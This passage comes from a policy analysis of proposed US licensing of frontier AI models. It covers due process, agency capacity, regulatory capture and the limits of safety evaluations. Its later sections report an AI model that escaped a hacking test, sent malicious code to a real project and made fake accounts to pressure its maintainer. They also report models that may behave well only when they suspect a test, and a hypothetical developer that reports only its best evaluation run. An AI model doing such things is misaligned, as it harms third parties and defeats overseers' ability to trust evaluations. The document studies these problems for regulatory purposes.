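LawAI describes the controls as a heavy-handed response that used potentially questionable powers and gave the company no due process. It considers the lack of due process a serious problem even if the decision was right, and wants Congress to fix it soon. A court might eventually have found that the department had exceeded its powers. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a law on economic emergencies did not let President Trump impose tariffs, so the justices are willing to read even a national security statute narrowly.

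The request that OpenAI limit its release of GPT-5.6 was even harder to challenge, because courts normally review final decisions, and here there was no order and OpenAI had agreed. A developer in that position could cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending booksellers official "advice" that hinted at prosecution. The developer would first have to persuade the court that its model is speech, and it would be suing officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

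### The Defense Department and Anthropic

One dispute between the government and an AI developer reached the courts. In February 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage military systems.

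Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the department had relied on two statutes with different routes for appeal. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's instruction and one of the designations on March 26. She found that the government had likely violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had likely denied the company due process. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's choice of technology during an armed conflict. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but free to work with other agencies. In August, the Center for American Progress wrote that the administration was still defending the designation in federal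 court.

One court checked the government within a month of the department's decision, but the other let a designation stand for the time being, and even a partial ban can drive away customers who do business with the military. Anthropic also had unusually good evidence, because officials had attacked it in public and Judge Lin could compare those attacks with the legal reasons they gave later.

A more careful licensing official who wanted to punish Larkmoor could ask for one more test, or decide that the remaining uncertainty was too great, and a court would be inclined to defer to him. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says before allowing its release, and notes that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". Such a demand would almost certainly be unconstitutional, but to challenge it, a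 developer would have to reveal it and risk a delay to its model.

Larkmoor could also argue that the agency had singled it out. Mark and Scher cite a case from 2000 in which a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, when it had asked her neighbors for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue, because a government needs a rational basis for treating one person worse than others in the same position. Mark and Scher think a developer would be very unlikely to win such a case, since the agency could nearly always point to some difference between two companies or their models. Favoritism would be easier to detect if the agency ran the same tests on every comparable model and published the results.

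The Center also suggests that Congress should be able to override a restriction on a model. This power would be limited, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting to do so. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto.

### Deadlines and appeals in the bills

The FRONTIER Act has detailed rules for challenging an emergency order. In the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer that chance promptly afterward.

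Larkmoor would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, Larkmoor would see all the information the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The order would end after 45 days or a week after the decision, whichever came first. If Larkmoor asked for a hearing the day after receiving the order, the order would last 38 days at most, unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. Larkmoor could also apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

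A developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, and it applies the usual test of whether the order was arbitrary. The order stays in force during the case unless the court says otherwise. The Secretary must publish final orders, with secrets redacted, but does not have to publish provisional ones. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days.

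| | Ordinary license under the APA | FRONTIER emergency order, July text | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and a chance to comply before withdrawal, with exceptions | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | None |
| Reasons | Brief statement of why the agency refused | Preliminary basis at first, then a full written finding | None |
| Time limit | "Reasonable time" | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |
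| Court review | After the final decision | After a final order | Only for constitutional violations or a plain excess of power |

FRONTIER would also stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model on the grounds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block any attempt. This clause looks like a response to the events of June 2026, but it might not have prevented them, because it covers only restrictions based on that risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls. If that was also his reason for imposing them, he could argue that FRONTIER did not apply. A stronger clause would cover any order that keeps Americans from using a model, whatever reason the government gives.

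These details come from the July version, and the revision announced in November may change them. In their announcement of the SAFE AI Act, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs and the other sponsors promise "due process" but don't say how long the government could take or who would hear an appeal. The act's emergency power would take effect long before most of its standards, so at first the Secretary could halt a model without the rules that would help a court judge whether he had a good reason.

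Deadlines matter most for the MONITOR Act, because no model could go on sale until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues mention neither a time limit nor a route of appeal. If the bill contains neither, the APA's defaults would apply, including its requirement that agencies act within a "reasonable time". A fixed limit would help Larkmoor only if the law also specified what happens when the limit passes. An overworked agency would let dangerous models through if approval were automatic, but automatic refusal would at least give Larkmoor a decision it could take to court.

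### Acting first and explaining later

The usual constitutional test for how much process a company should get weighs what the company stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that more process would prevent, and how much delay would harm the government's interests. For AI, the answer depends on how a developer plans to release its model. If Larkmoor is about to publish the weights, a week of hearings could make an order pointless. If it will keep the model on its own machines, the agency usually has time to talk with the company first.

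Even a short conversation can prevent a mistake. After the June controls, Anthropic found that several weaker models could do what had worried the government. If the department had given the company a day's warning, they could have discussed this before millions of people lost access. During an attack, a day would be too long to wait, so the agency should be able to act within minutes and give its reasons the same evening.

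FRONTIER roughly follows this pattern, but it delays court review for too long. Until there is a final order, a developer can go to court only to argue that the law, or the Secretary's position under it, is unconstitutional. That exception does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished the developer for something it said. Like the June controls, a provisional order could harm a developer and end before a judge could examine why it was issued. Congress could fix this by letting courts hear retaliation claims immediately, while the order stays in force.

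## Could an agency run such a regime, and whom would it favor?

Deadlines and written reasons help a developer only if the agency has people who can interpret the test results in time. The obvious candidate, CAISI, has a small budget, and no law obliges anyone to follow its advice. Critics of licensing doubt that any agency could keep up with the leading developers. Some also expect such an agency to end up protecting those developers from competition.

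### Staff, money and time

A licensing agency has to write criteria, review applications, watch for violations and withdraw licenses. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire enough people to do this, since fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs take government jobs. Renewals and updated models would add to the agency's work.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work to CAISI, has more than three times its staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. The figures differ mainly because Transformer counts a temporary loan. The think tank IFP has estimated what CAISI would need to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks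 of it, but the plan doesn't ask it to license developers. The White House's request for 2027 includes money for 34 new positions in AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

| Yearly funding for CAISI | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress for 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, plus the loan |
| $20 million | The most a House bill could authorize under a committee ceiling |
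| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for the full list of tasks |
| $100 million | Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 |
| $850 million | The same share of government spending as in Britain |

IFP puts the full cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 specialists if it spent nothing on computing power or anything else. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing that CAISI could use more resources, FedScoop reported.

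Congress could also make the licensees pay, as it does with nuclear plants. Split among five developers, $84 million is about $17 million each. A company in the top class of the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would add about half a percent to its costs. Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992. The agency's median review time was 2.8 years in the period before the fees, and for standard applications it had fallen to about ten months by 2018. Guha and colleagues note that researchers who studied the change warn that some of the time saved may come from relying on less evidence.

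The agency's workload depends heavily on what counts as a new model. In the spring and early summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone launched Mythos, GPT-5.5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If five developers each submitted six models a year and each review took 30 days, the agency would have two or three reviews under way at any time, which a team of a few dozen could probably handle. If each model also had ten updates that needed a full review, there would be about 27 under way at once. The FDA cleared 221 medical devices containing AI in 2023, so a large agency can manage hundreds of decisions a year, but each of those devices had a narrow use that its reviewers understood.

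Developing standards may take longer than hiring staff. Federal researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published their first standard in 1986, and airports and visa offices did not all take ten fingerprints until 2008. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds the same problem in OpenAI's plan for federal rules, which depends on ways of measuring loss of control that nobody has yet agreed on. She points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

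Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, instead concludes from these delays that the government should start building an expert agency now, because it may need to regulate AI seriously within a few years and can't build such an agency in months. This is a good argument for funding CAISI, but a weaker one for making every release wait for CAISI's approval before the agency is ready.

CAISI's problems in 2026 were also political. In April, the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and in November the center still had no permanent leader. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the Commerce Department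 restricted it, but Transformer concludes that the decision came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders and that the test results had little influence on it. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

A bigger budget would not have changed any of that. A statute could help by setting out the center's duties and requiring it to publish its findings, so that an official who overruled them would have to do so openly. But agencies also neglect powers they already have. Guha and colleagues cite a review of clinical trials in which almost 55 percent of the sample broke federal rules on reporting results. The law allowed thousands of dollars in penalties, but officials had avoided imposing them. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen likewise told the Washington Examiner that the June draft was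 "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

### China's compulsory registration

China already processes applications on a large scale. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company that fails cannot lawfully launch the service, so registration works much like a license. The administration reported 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year. Provincial offices do much of the first review.

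Approval depends mostly on the model's answers. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of people's rights. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It must also answer at least 95 percent of another set, which covers subjects such as Chinese history and politics, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also question the models directly.

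These tests are quick because an official can read an answer and decide whether it is acceptable. Testing whether a model helps somebody make a biological weapon takes experts, weeks of work and a comparison with what the person could do without it. The pass marks would also be unsuitable for weapons tests, because a government may tolerate an awkward remark about history in one answer out of ten, but not working instructions for a virus. The rules also cover only public services, so a Chinese developer can use a powerful model internally without registering it.

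China's experience therefore shows that a government can handle the volume. It offers little evidence about whether an agency could judge catastrophic risks, and an American agency that copied China's political tests would violate the First Amendment.

### Would licenses protect the largest developers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected training to become cheap enough for many people to do without permission. They also argued that licensing would leave the legal market to a few companies, and that thousands of products built on the same few models would share those models' flaws. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommended making society more resilient to misuse instead of trying to limit who has the technology.

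Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was more worried about political power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), he argued that controls on development would give a few companies and governments full use of the most powerful models, while everyone else got whatever limited product the companies chose to sell. He wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead.

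Evidence from other industries gives some support to the economic part of this argument. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.1 billion, though much of that pays for research that a careful company would do anyway. They also cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health occupations. Stanford HAI adds that licensing could hinder safety research by people with few resources.

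The usual reply is that a license for frontier developers would cover only a few companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that most AI companies would have no duties under FRONTIER. A company able to spend $1 billion on AI is unlikely to give up because a license costs another $50 million.

This answer works well for companies that intend to stay small, but less well for a start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier, when it may have little revenue and its investors are impatient. The agency could reduce the cost by testing a company's first frontier model for free and basing fees on revenue. Guha and colleagues suggest a trial period before licensing begins, in which companies test products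 under the regulator's supervision and both sides learn what the rules should say.

None of this answers Howard, because he fears exactly this kind of arrangement, in which five companies have a government license to build the most powerful models. But under his alternative, where anyone may build and publish any model, more people would gain the power to do great harm. How to weigh these dangers depends partly on how capable the models are, and the models of 2023 were much weaker than those the government held back in 2026.

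Large companies can also gain from a license by influencing its terms. An agency that keeps revising its tests needs advice, and the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan would require public notice and comment on changes to binding rules, partly to keep revisions from leading to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. That procedure is slow, but Congress could let the agency change a test immediately and take comments afterward.

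### OpenAI's changing position

Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made many people suspicious. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* says economists were less surprised than most, because an established company can absorb the cost of approval more easily than a start-up can. It doesn't question the sincerity of Altman's concern about safety.

OpenAI later moved away from that position. In June 2023, it told the Commerce Department that it supported registration and licensing for future, highly capable models. In August 2024, it opposed California's SB 1047, which did not even require a license, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025, it proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and developers, with relief from state laws. Two months later, when Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman what would happen if the United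 States adopted a heavy-handed prior-approval system like Europe's, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

In June 2026, OpenAI returned partway to its earlier position. Its new plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and developers could release them if CAISI missed its deadline. As Khan says, the requirement would therefore be binding only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

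The explanation is partly political. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how safety dominated discussion in 2023, then gave way to fears of overregulation and of losing to China. Altman had also said from the start that his proposal was for future models, so he could oppose licensing the models of 2025 without contradicting himself. That defense is harder to make for 2026, because OpenAI's plan reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, yet still gives the evaluator no power to stop a release.

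The changes count against the simplest version of the capture theory. OpenAI was far richer and better established in 2025 than in 2023, so a license should have been worth more to it as a barrier to competitors, yet it had stopped asking for one. The company may have decided that delays to its own releases would hurt it more than a barrier would help. Or it may have preferred an evaluation that can't block a release, combined with federal rules that override the states, which would give a large developer a government test at little risk. Either way, a company's support or opposition is poor evidence of whether a licensing law would serve the public.

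### Boeing and the borrowed inspectors

An agency short of experts can let other people do its checks. The Federal Aviation Administration has done this for decades by authorizing employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve work on its behalf. In 2019, its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do everything itself.

He was testifying because two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated nearly nine in ten of the plane's certification plans to Boeing by late 2016. Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS much more powerful than first designed, and key FAA officials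 did not know. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had understood too little about the program to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

Boeing employees did the checking, and their careers depended on the company. In a 2016 company survey that a House committee later published, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. By then, Congress had given the FAA power to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and had forbidden managers to interfere with them.

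The verification organizations that FRONTIER would license are in a better position because they would be separate companies, but each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI already rely entirely on tests by the developers or by assessors they selected.

King thinks competition will keep the verifiers rigorous, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and the government can revoke a bad verifier's license. The idea comes from a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal, still presents such markets as part of the legal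 infrastructure that AI needs.

King gives reasons for verifiers to be quick and competent, but no commercial reason for them to be strict. Developers will also pay the auditors under Illinois' law, and Bullock expects that those auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. There would be only about five large customers, so a verifier that offended one could lose a fifth of its market.

Guha and colleagues cite randomized trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds rather than by the companies they audited. They also describe how HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit after apparently limiting what the auditor could examine. Anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

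Bullock thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest and minimum standards could prevent the worst of this. The agency could provide a stronger remedy by assigning the verifiers and paying them from a fund that the developers finance. It could also inspect the verifiers' work, as a board created after the Enron scandal does with the auditors of public companies. The agency would still need its own experts to recognize a bad audit, which the FAA could not do with MCAS because it didn't know enough about the program. Khan suggests that the government could do the testing itself because there are so few frontier developers, and that this might be faster and more independent. Government testing looks far more affordable for AI than for aircraft, based on IFP's figures.

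### Foreign developers and published weights

Koonin objects that no country can control frontier AI development alone, because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions pursue it, researchers publish their methods, and computing power is for sale. An American license to train would not bind a company that trains its models in China. Developers might also move abroad or stay just outside the rules. When the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit.

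A license to sell would reach further, because Congress could require foreign developers to obtain one before serving American customers, as it does with foreign drug companies. Developers that want American revenue would have a reason to apply, just as American developers comply with European rules to sell in Europe. Officials could enforce the requirement through app stores, payment companies and cloud providers.

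A licensing regime would do much less about weights that anyone can download. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. An American licensing agency could have forbidden cloud companies to host the model and businesses to use it. Most of them would have obeyed, but a criminal with a copy and enough computing power would not have, so the restriction would have worked best on the users least likely to do harm.

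Licensing could also put American developers at a disadvantage. If Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, had to wait three months for approval, customers abroad could switch to a Chinese model of similar quality. Guha and colleagues also expect demand inside the United States to give foreign suppliers an incentive to evade a licensing law.

Supporters of licensing can answer that holding back the leading American models still gives defenders a head start. That head start may be short, since Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 only weeks after the government held both back. A few weeks is enough time to repair some software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

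Once a foreign model's weights are public, an agency's expertise is more useful than its power to refuse a license. NIST, which houses CAISI, reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after its release. CAISI didn't need permission from the developer, Z.ai, because anyone can test a model they can download. If CAISI found that such a model could attack power grids, it could warn grid operators and tell them what to fix.

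## Can a license be granted without relying on evaluation results?

Several structural criteria seem to depend on testing. The right level of security depends on what a thief could do with the model. The right amount of insurance depends on how much damage the model could cause, and a board committee that can halt a release needs some reason to do so. If every condition depends on evaluations, the license in effect has only one condition, and Congress might do better to require tests and drop the rest of the license.

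The argument conflates the claim that some licensing decisions need evaluation results with the stronger claim that a license adds nothing to those results. The first claim doesn't imply the second. For example, no state will license a driver who has failed the driving test, but states also check drivers' eyesight and can take the license away for drunk driving.

A license would also give the tests legal force. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed the institute. A licensing law could have kept the model off the market until AISI had examined it.

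### Where a license needs evaluations

An agency can most easily do without evaluations when deciding who needs a license. It can set a training compute threshold instead, though this covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

A regulator can also avoid relying on evaluation results when it decides how strict a condition should be, by setting the same requirement for every applicant, whatever the applicant's own results. Lawmakers would still need some reason to think that models of a certain size are dangerous, and they would get it largely from tests of earlier models.

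An agency has no similar way to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic reported that its new classifier stopped the technique that had worried officials about Fable. Nobody could have confirmed this by inspecting the company's physical security, directors or finances; someone had to try the technique repeatedly. An agency that refuses to look at such results can only forbid every release or allow releases without knowing whether the safeguards work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, predicts that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment.

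### Three questions for each condition

The table shows whether each structural criterion meets three conditions: an inspector can check it without running the model, the right level is the same for every model, and failing it would justify refusing a license. A criterion that meets all three does not depend on evaluations.

| Condition | Can an inspector check it without running the model? | Does the right level depend on what the model can do? | Would failing it justify refusal? |
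|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Yes | Yes, above a basic minimum | Yes, below the minimum |
| Containment of models inside the company | Partly: she can see the barriers but not whether they will hold | Yes | Yes |
| Honest, competent managers | Yes | Honesty no, competence somewhat | Yes for dishonesty, less clearly for inexperience |
| Limits on foreign control | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, if Congress sets the limit |
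| A committee that can stop a release | Yes, though not whether it would dare to | No | Yes, if there is none |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Only if the company refuses to fix it |
| Insurance | Yes | Not for a fixed sum | Yes, though insurance pays for harm more than it prevents it |

The requirements for honesty, the committee and employee protection depend least on evaluation results. The security and insurance requirements could depend on them just as little if Congress set fixed levels. An agency could therefore refuse a license on several grounds without consulting test results.

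An agency generally needs evaluation results to grant a license. A developer that meets every condition in the table is careful, honest and solvent, but its model might still help somebody make a nerve agent. The main exception is permission to train a model and run it in isolation, which the agency has to grant or refuse before there is anything to test.

How much a well-run company reduces the risk depends on where the risk comes from. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic could make its models safe if that mainly takes operational excellence and people who care about the future. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. Structural criteria would cover most of the risk in the first case, but in the second a developer could meet all of them and still not know how to make its model safe.

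Another problem with the collapse argument is that evaluations depend heavily on the company. A developer chooses which version of a model to submit, how many times to run a test and which runs to report. Even an agency that does its own testing usually gets the model from the developer. Test results are therefore much less reliable when nobody has checked the developer.

### Three developers and three kinds of license

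Suppose three hypothetical developers ask to release a model.

- **Larkmoor** has weak security. Its model could help people attack power grids, but its safeguards block nearly all such requests. Former employees' accounts can still open the folder with the weights.
- **Pellworth** has poor governance. Its chief executive overrules the safety staff. He had them run the evaluation six times and sent the agency only the best result.
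- **Dunmere** has good security, honest managers and ample insurance. Its model is an agent that works alone for days. In 3 of 100 simulated tasks, the agent attacked a company that had nothing to do with the task, and Dunmere's engineers can't explain why.

| Developer | Tests only | Structural criteria only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor | Gets a license | Refused | Refused |
| Pellworth | Gets a license, unless the agency repeats the tests | Refused, if inspectors learn what happened | Refused, if inspectors or repeated tests expose the problem |
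| Dunmere | Refused, if the agency counts doubt as failure | Gets a license | Refused, if the agency counts doubt as failure |

Larkmoor's test results are accurate for the model its customers will use, but a thief who stole that model could remove its safeguards. The agency could test the model with its safeguards off and learn that a theft would be dangerous. To find out whether a theft is likely, it would have to look at the accounts, and it would then be using a structural criterion.

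If Pellworth's model has a 30 percent probability of passing on any one run, six runs give it an 88 percent probability of passing at least once. An agency that repeated the tests would probably see the model fail. But Pellworth will update the model next month, and the same chief executive will decide what to tell the agency about it. Inspectors who rely on documents might miss the five failed runs, which are not in the file. They would have to hear about them from the staff.

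Structural criteria have no effect on Dunmere, since the company has done nothing wrong. Only the tests give the agency a reason to hesitate.

These cases suggest that some decisions need evaluations and that a license can add something to evaluations. They don't show that a license should have as many conditions as possible. Each added condition can block more applicants, including some that deserve a license. If a sound developer has a 90 percent chance of passing each of four independent checks, on its model, security, governance and finances, it has only a 66 percent chance of passing all four at the first attempt.

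The harm from a wrong refusal depends on how quickly the developer can fix the fault. Larkmoor can close the accounts in an afternoon. Pellworth needs a new chief executive, or somebody with the power to overrule the current one, which could take months. Dunmere may not know how to fix its fault, because its engineers don't understand what went wrong.

The agency could also use structural criteria to decide how much risk to accept when the tests are unclear. It might let Dunmere offer its agent to a few vetted customers, on systems cut off from the internet, with complete logs and a working off switch. Dunmere's good record makes it more likely that someone will notice and report the next attack, though the agent's behavior is just as worrying. Granting Pellworth the same terms would be riskier because its chief executive might conceal the attack.

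### How much a good test result proves

According to *Certified Safe*, the company that made the poisonous medicine of 1937 cleared it for flavor, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory, and nobody tested it for toxicity until patients had died. AI testers today measure more relevant things, but two sets of findings from October 2026 show that an agency could conclude little from a passed test.

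The first concerns Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (behavior their developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

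An agency could grant a license because a model can't do much harm, but the license should not last long. That model's safety is no evidence that a more capable successor would be safe, even one from the same company with the same safeguards. The agency would need to decide again after each substantial gain in ability, so it would rely heavily on capability tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes these tests less dependable for at least one important kind of work.

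In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, almost four months after the date it covers. If a licensing agency took that long, it might not learn that a model needed stricter conditions until customers had used it for months.

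The October review was fairly lightweight, as Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it didn't remove anything. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A licensing agency could demand the underlying data and publish its conclusions without the company's consent.

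The other findings come from AISI, which in July 2026 gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off.

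AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. It has since tightened its security and says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A licensing agency would therefore have to check a powerful model's containment before it could safely order the tests. This is another case in which an evaluation depends on a structural criterion.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then examined whether the attack was a fluke. They wrote 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking task and a clearly stated target, and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to anyone other than that target. The table gives the results for five of the models.

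| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | What makes the figure hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Little: in only 2% of runs did its reasoning raise the possibility of an alignment test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | In 89% of runs, it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often |
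| Opus 5.5 | 0% | The same |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |

An agency that licensed every model with a rate below 1 percent would have approved the last three, perhaps for the wrong reasons. Anthropic's newer models may be better behaved than Mythos 5, or they may behave well when they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might not find the attack difficult. To tell such cases apart, the agency would have to read the models' reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behavior.

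Small samples add to the problem. If a model makes no attacks in 300 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the model would attack someone about 1,000 times in 100,000 similar tasks for customers.

Asking models what they would do is no substitute for observing what they do. In a reconstruction of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues changed Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued attacking in every run they observed with all 16 pieces of evidence. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. An agency that based a license on the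 model's answers would have judged it far too favorably.

Bad results are easier to act on than good ones, though they can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra, for example, might behave better if it believed that its targets were real. But Mythos 5 called its real victims "personas" in July, so a model's belief that nobody can get hurt is a weak reason to discount its bad behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. An agency that followed this advice could refuse a license after a bad result more confidently than it could grant one after a good result.

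That difference weakens the case for licensing on tests alone and the case for licensing without them. If tests can't establish that a model is safe, a license based only on tests will sometimes let a dangerous model through, so the agency will also need secure weights, honest reports and someone able to stop the service. But an agency that dropped the tests would have approved Mythos 5 as readily as Opus 5.5, because the same company made both.

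### Safety cases

An agency could instead ask the developer for a safety case. The developer states a conclusion, for example that releasing the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The safety case combines test results, security audits and monitoring records in one argument, and the regulator looks for weak points in it. Mark and Scher say approval regulation would require developers to make a safety case for release before development begins, so the developer would have to add the test results later.

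Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 report that METR reviewed, shows what a license application might look like, though it isn't one. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four kinds of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Other claims address how likely the company is to prevent harm if a model is misaligned, and the report describes the company's monitoring, isolated test environments and security for model weights. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI, but a regulator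 should probably give that review little weight.

Laying out the argument this way lets a regulator ask whether the pieces of evidence are independent, which a list of test scores does not show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, and that each of three findings cuts the odds to a third. If the findings are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 108, a probability of just under 1 percent. If all three come from tests that the model could recognize, they may together be worth only one finding, which would leave the odds at 1 to 12, a probability of nearly 8 percent.

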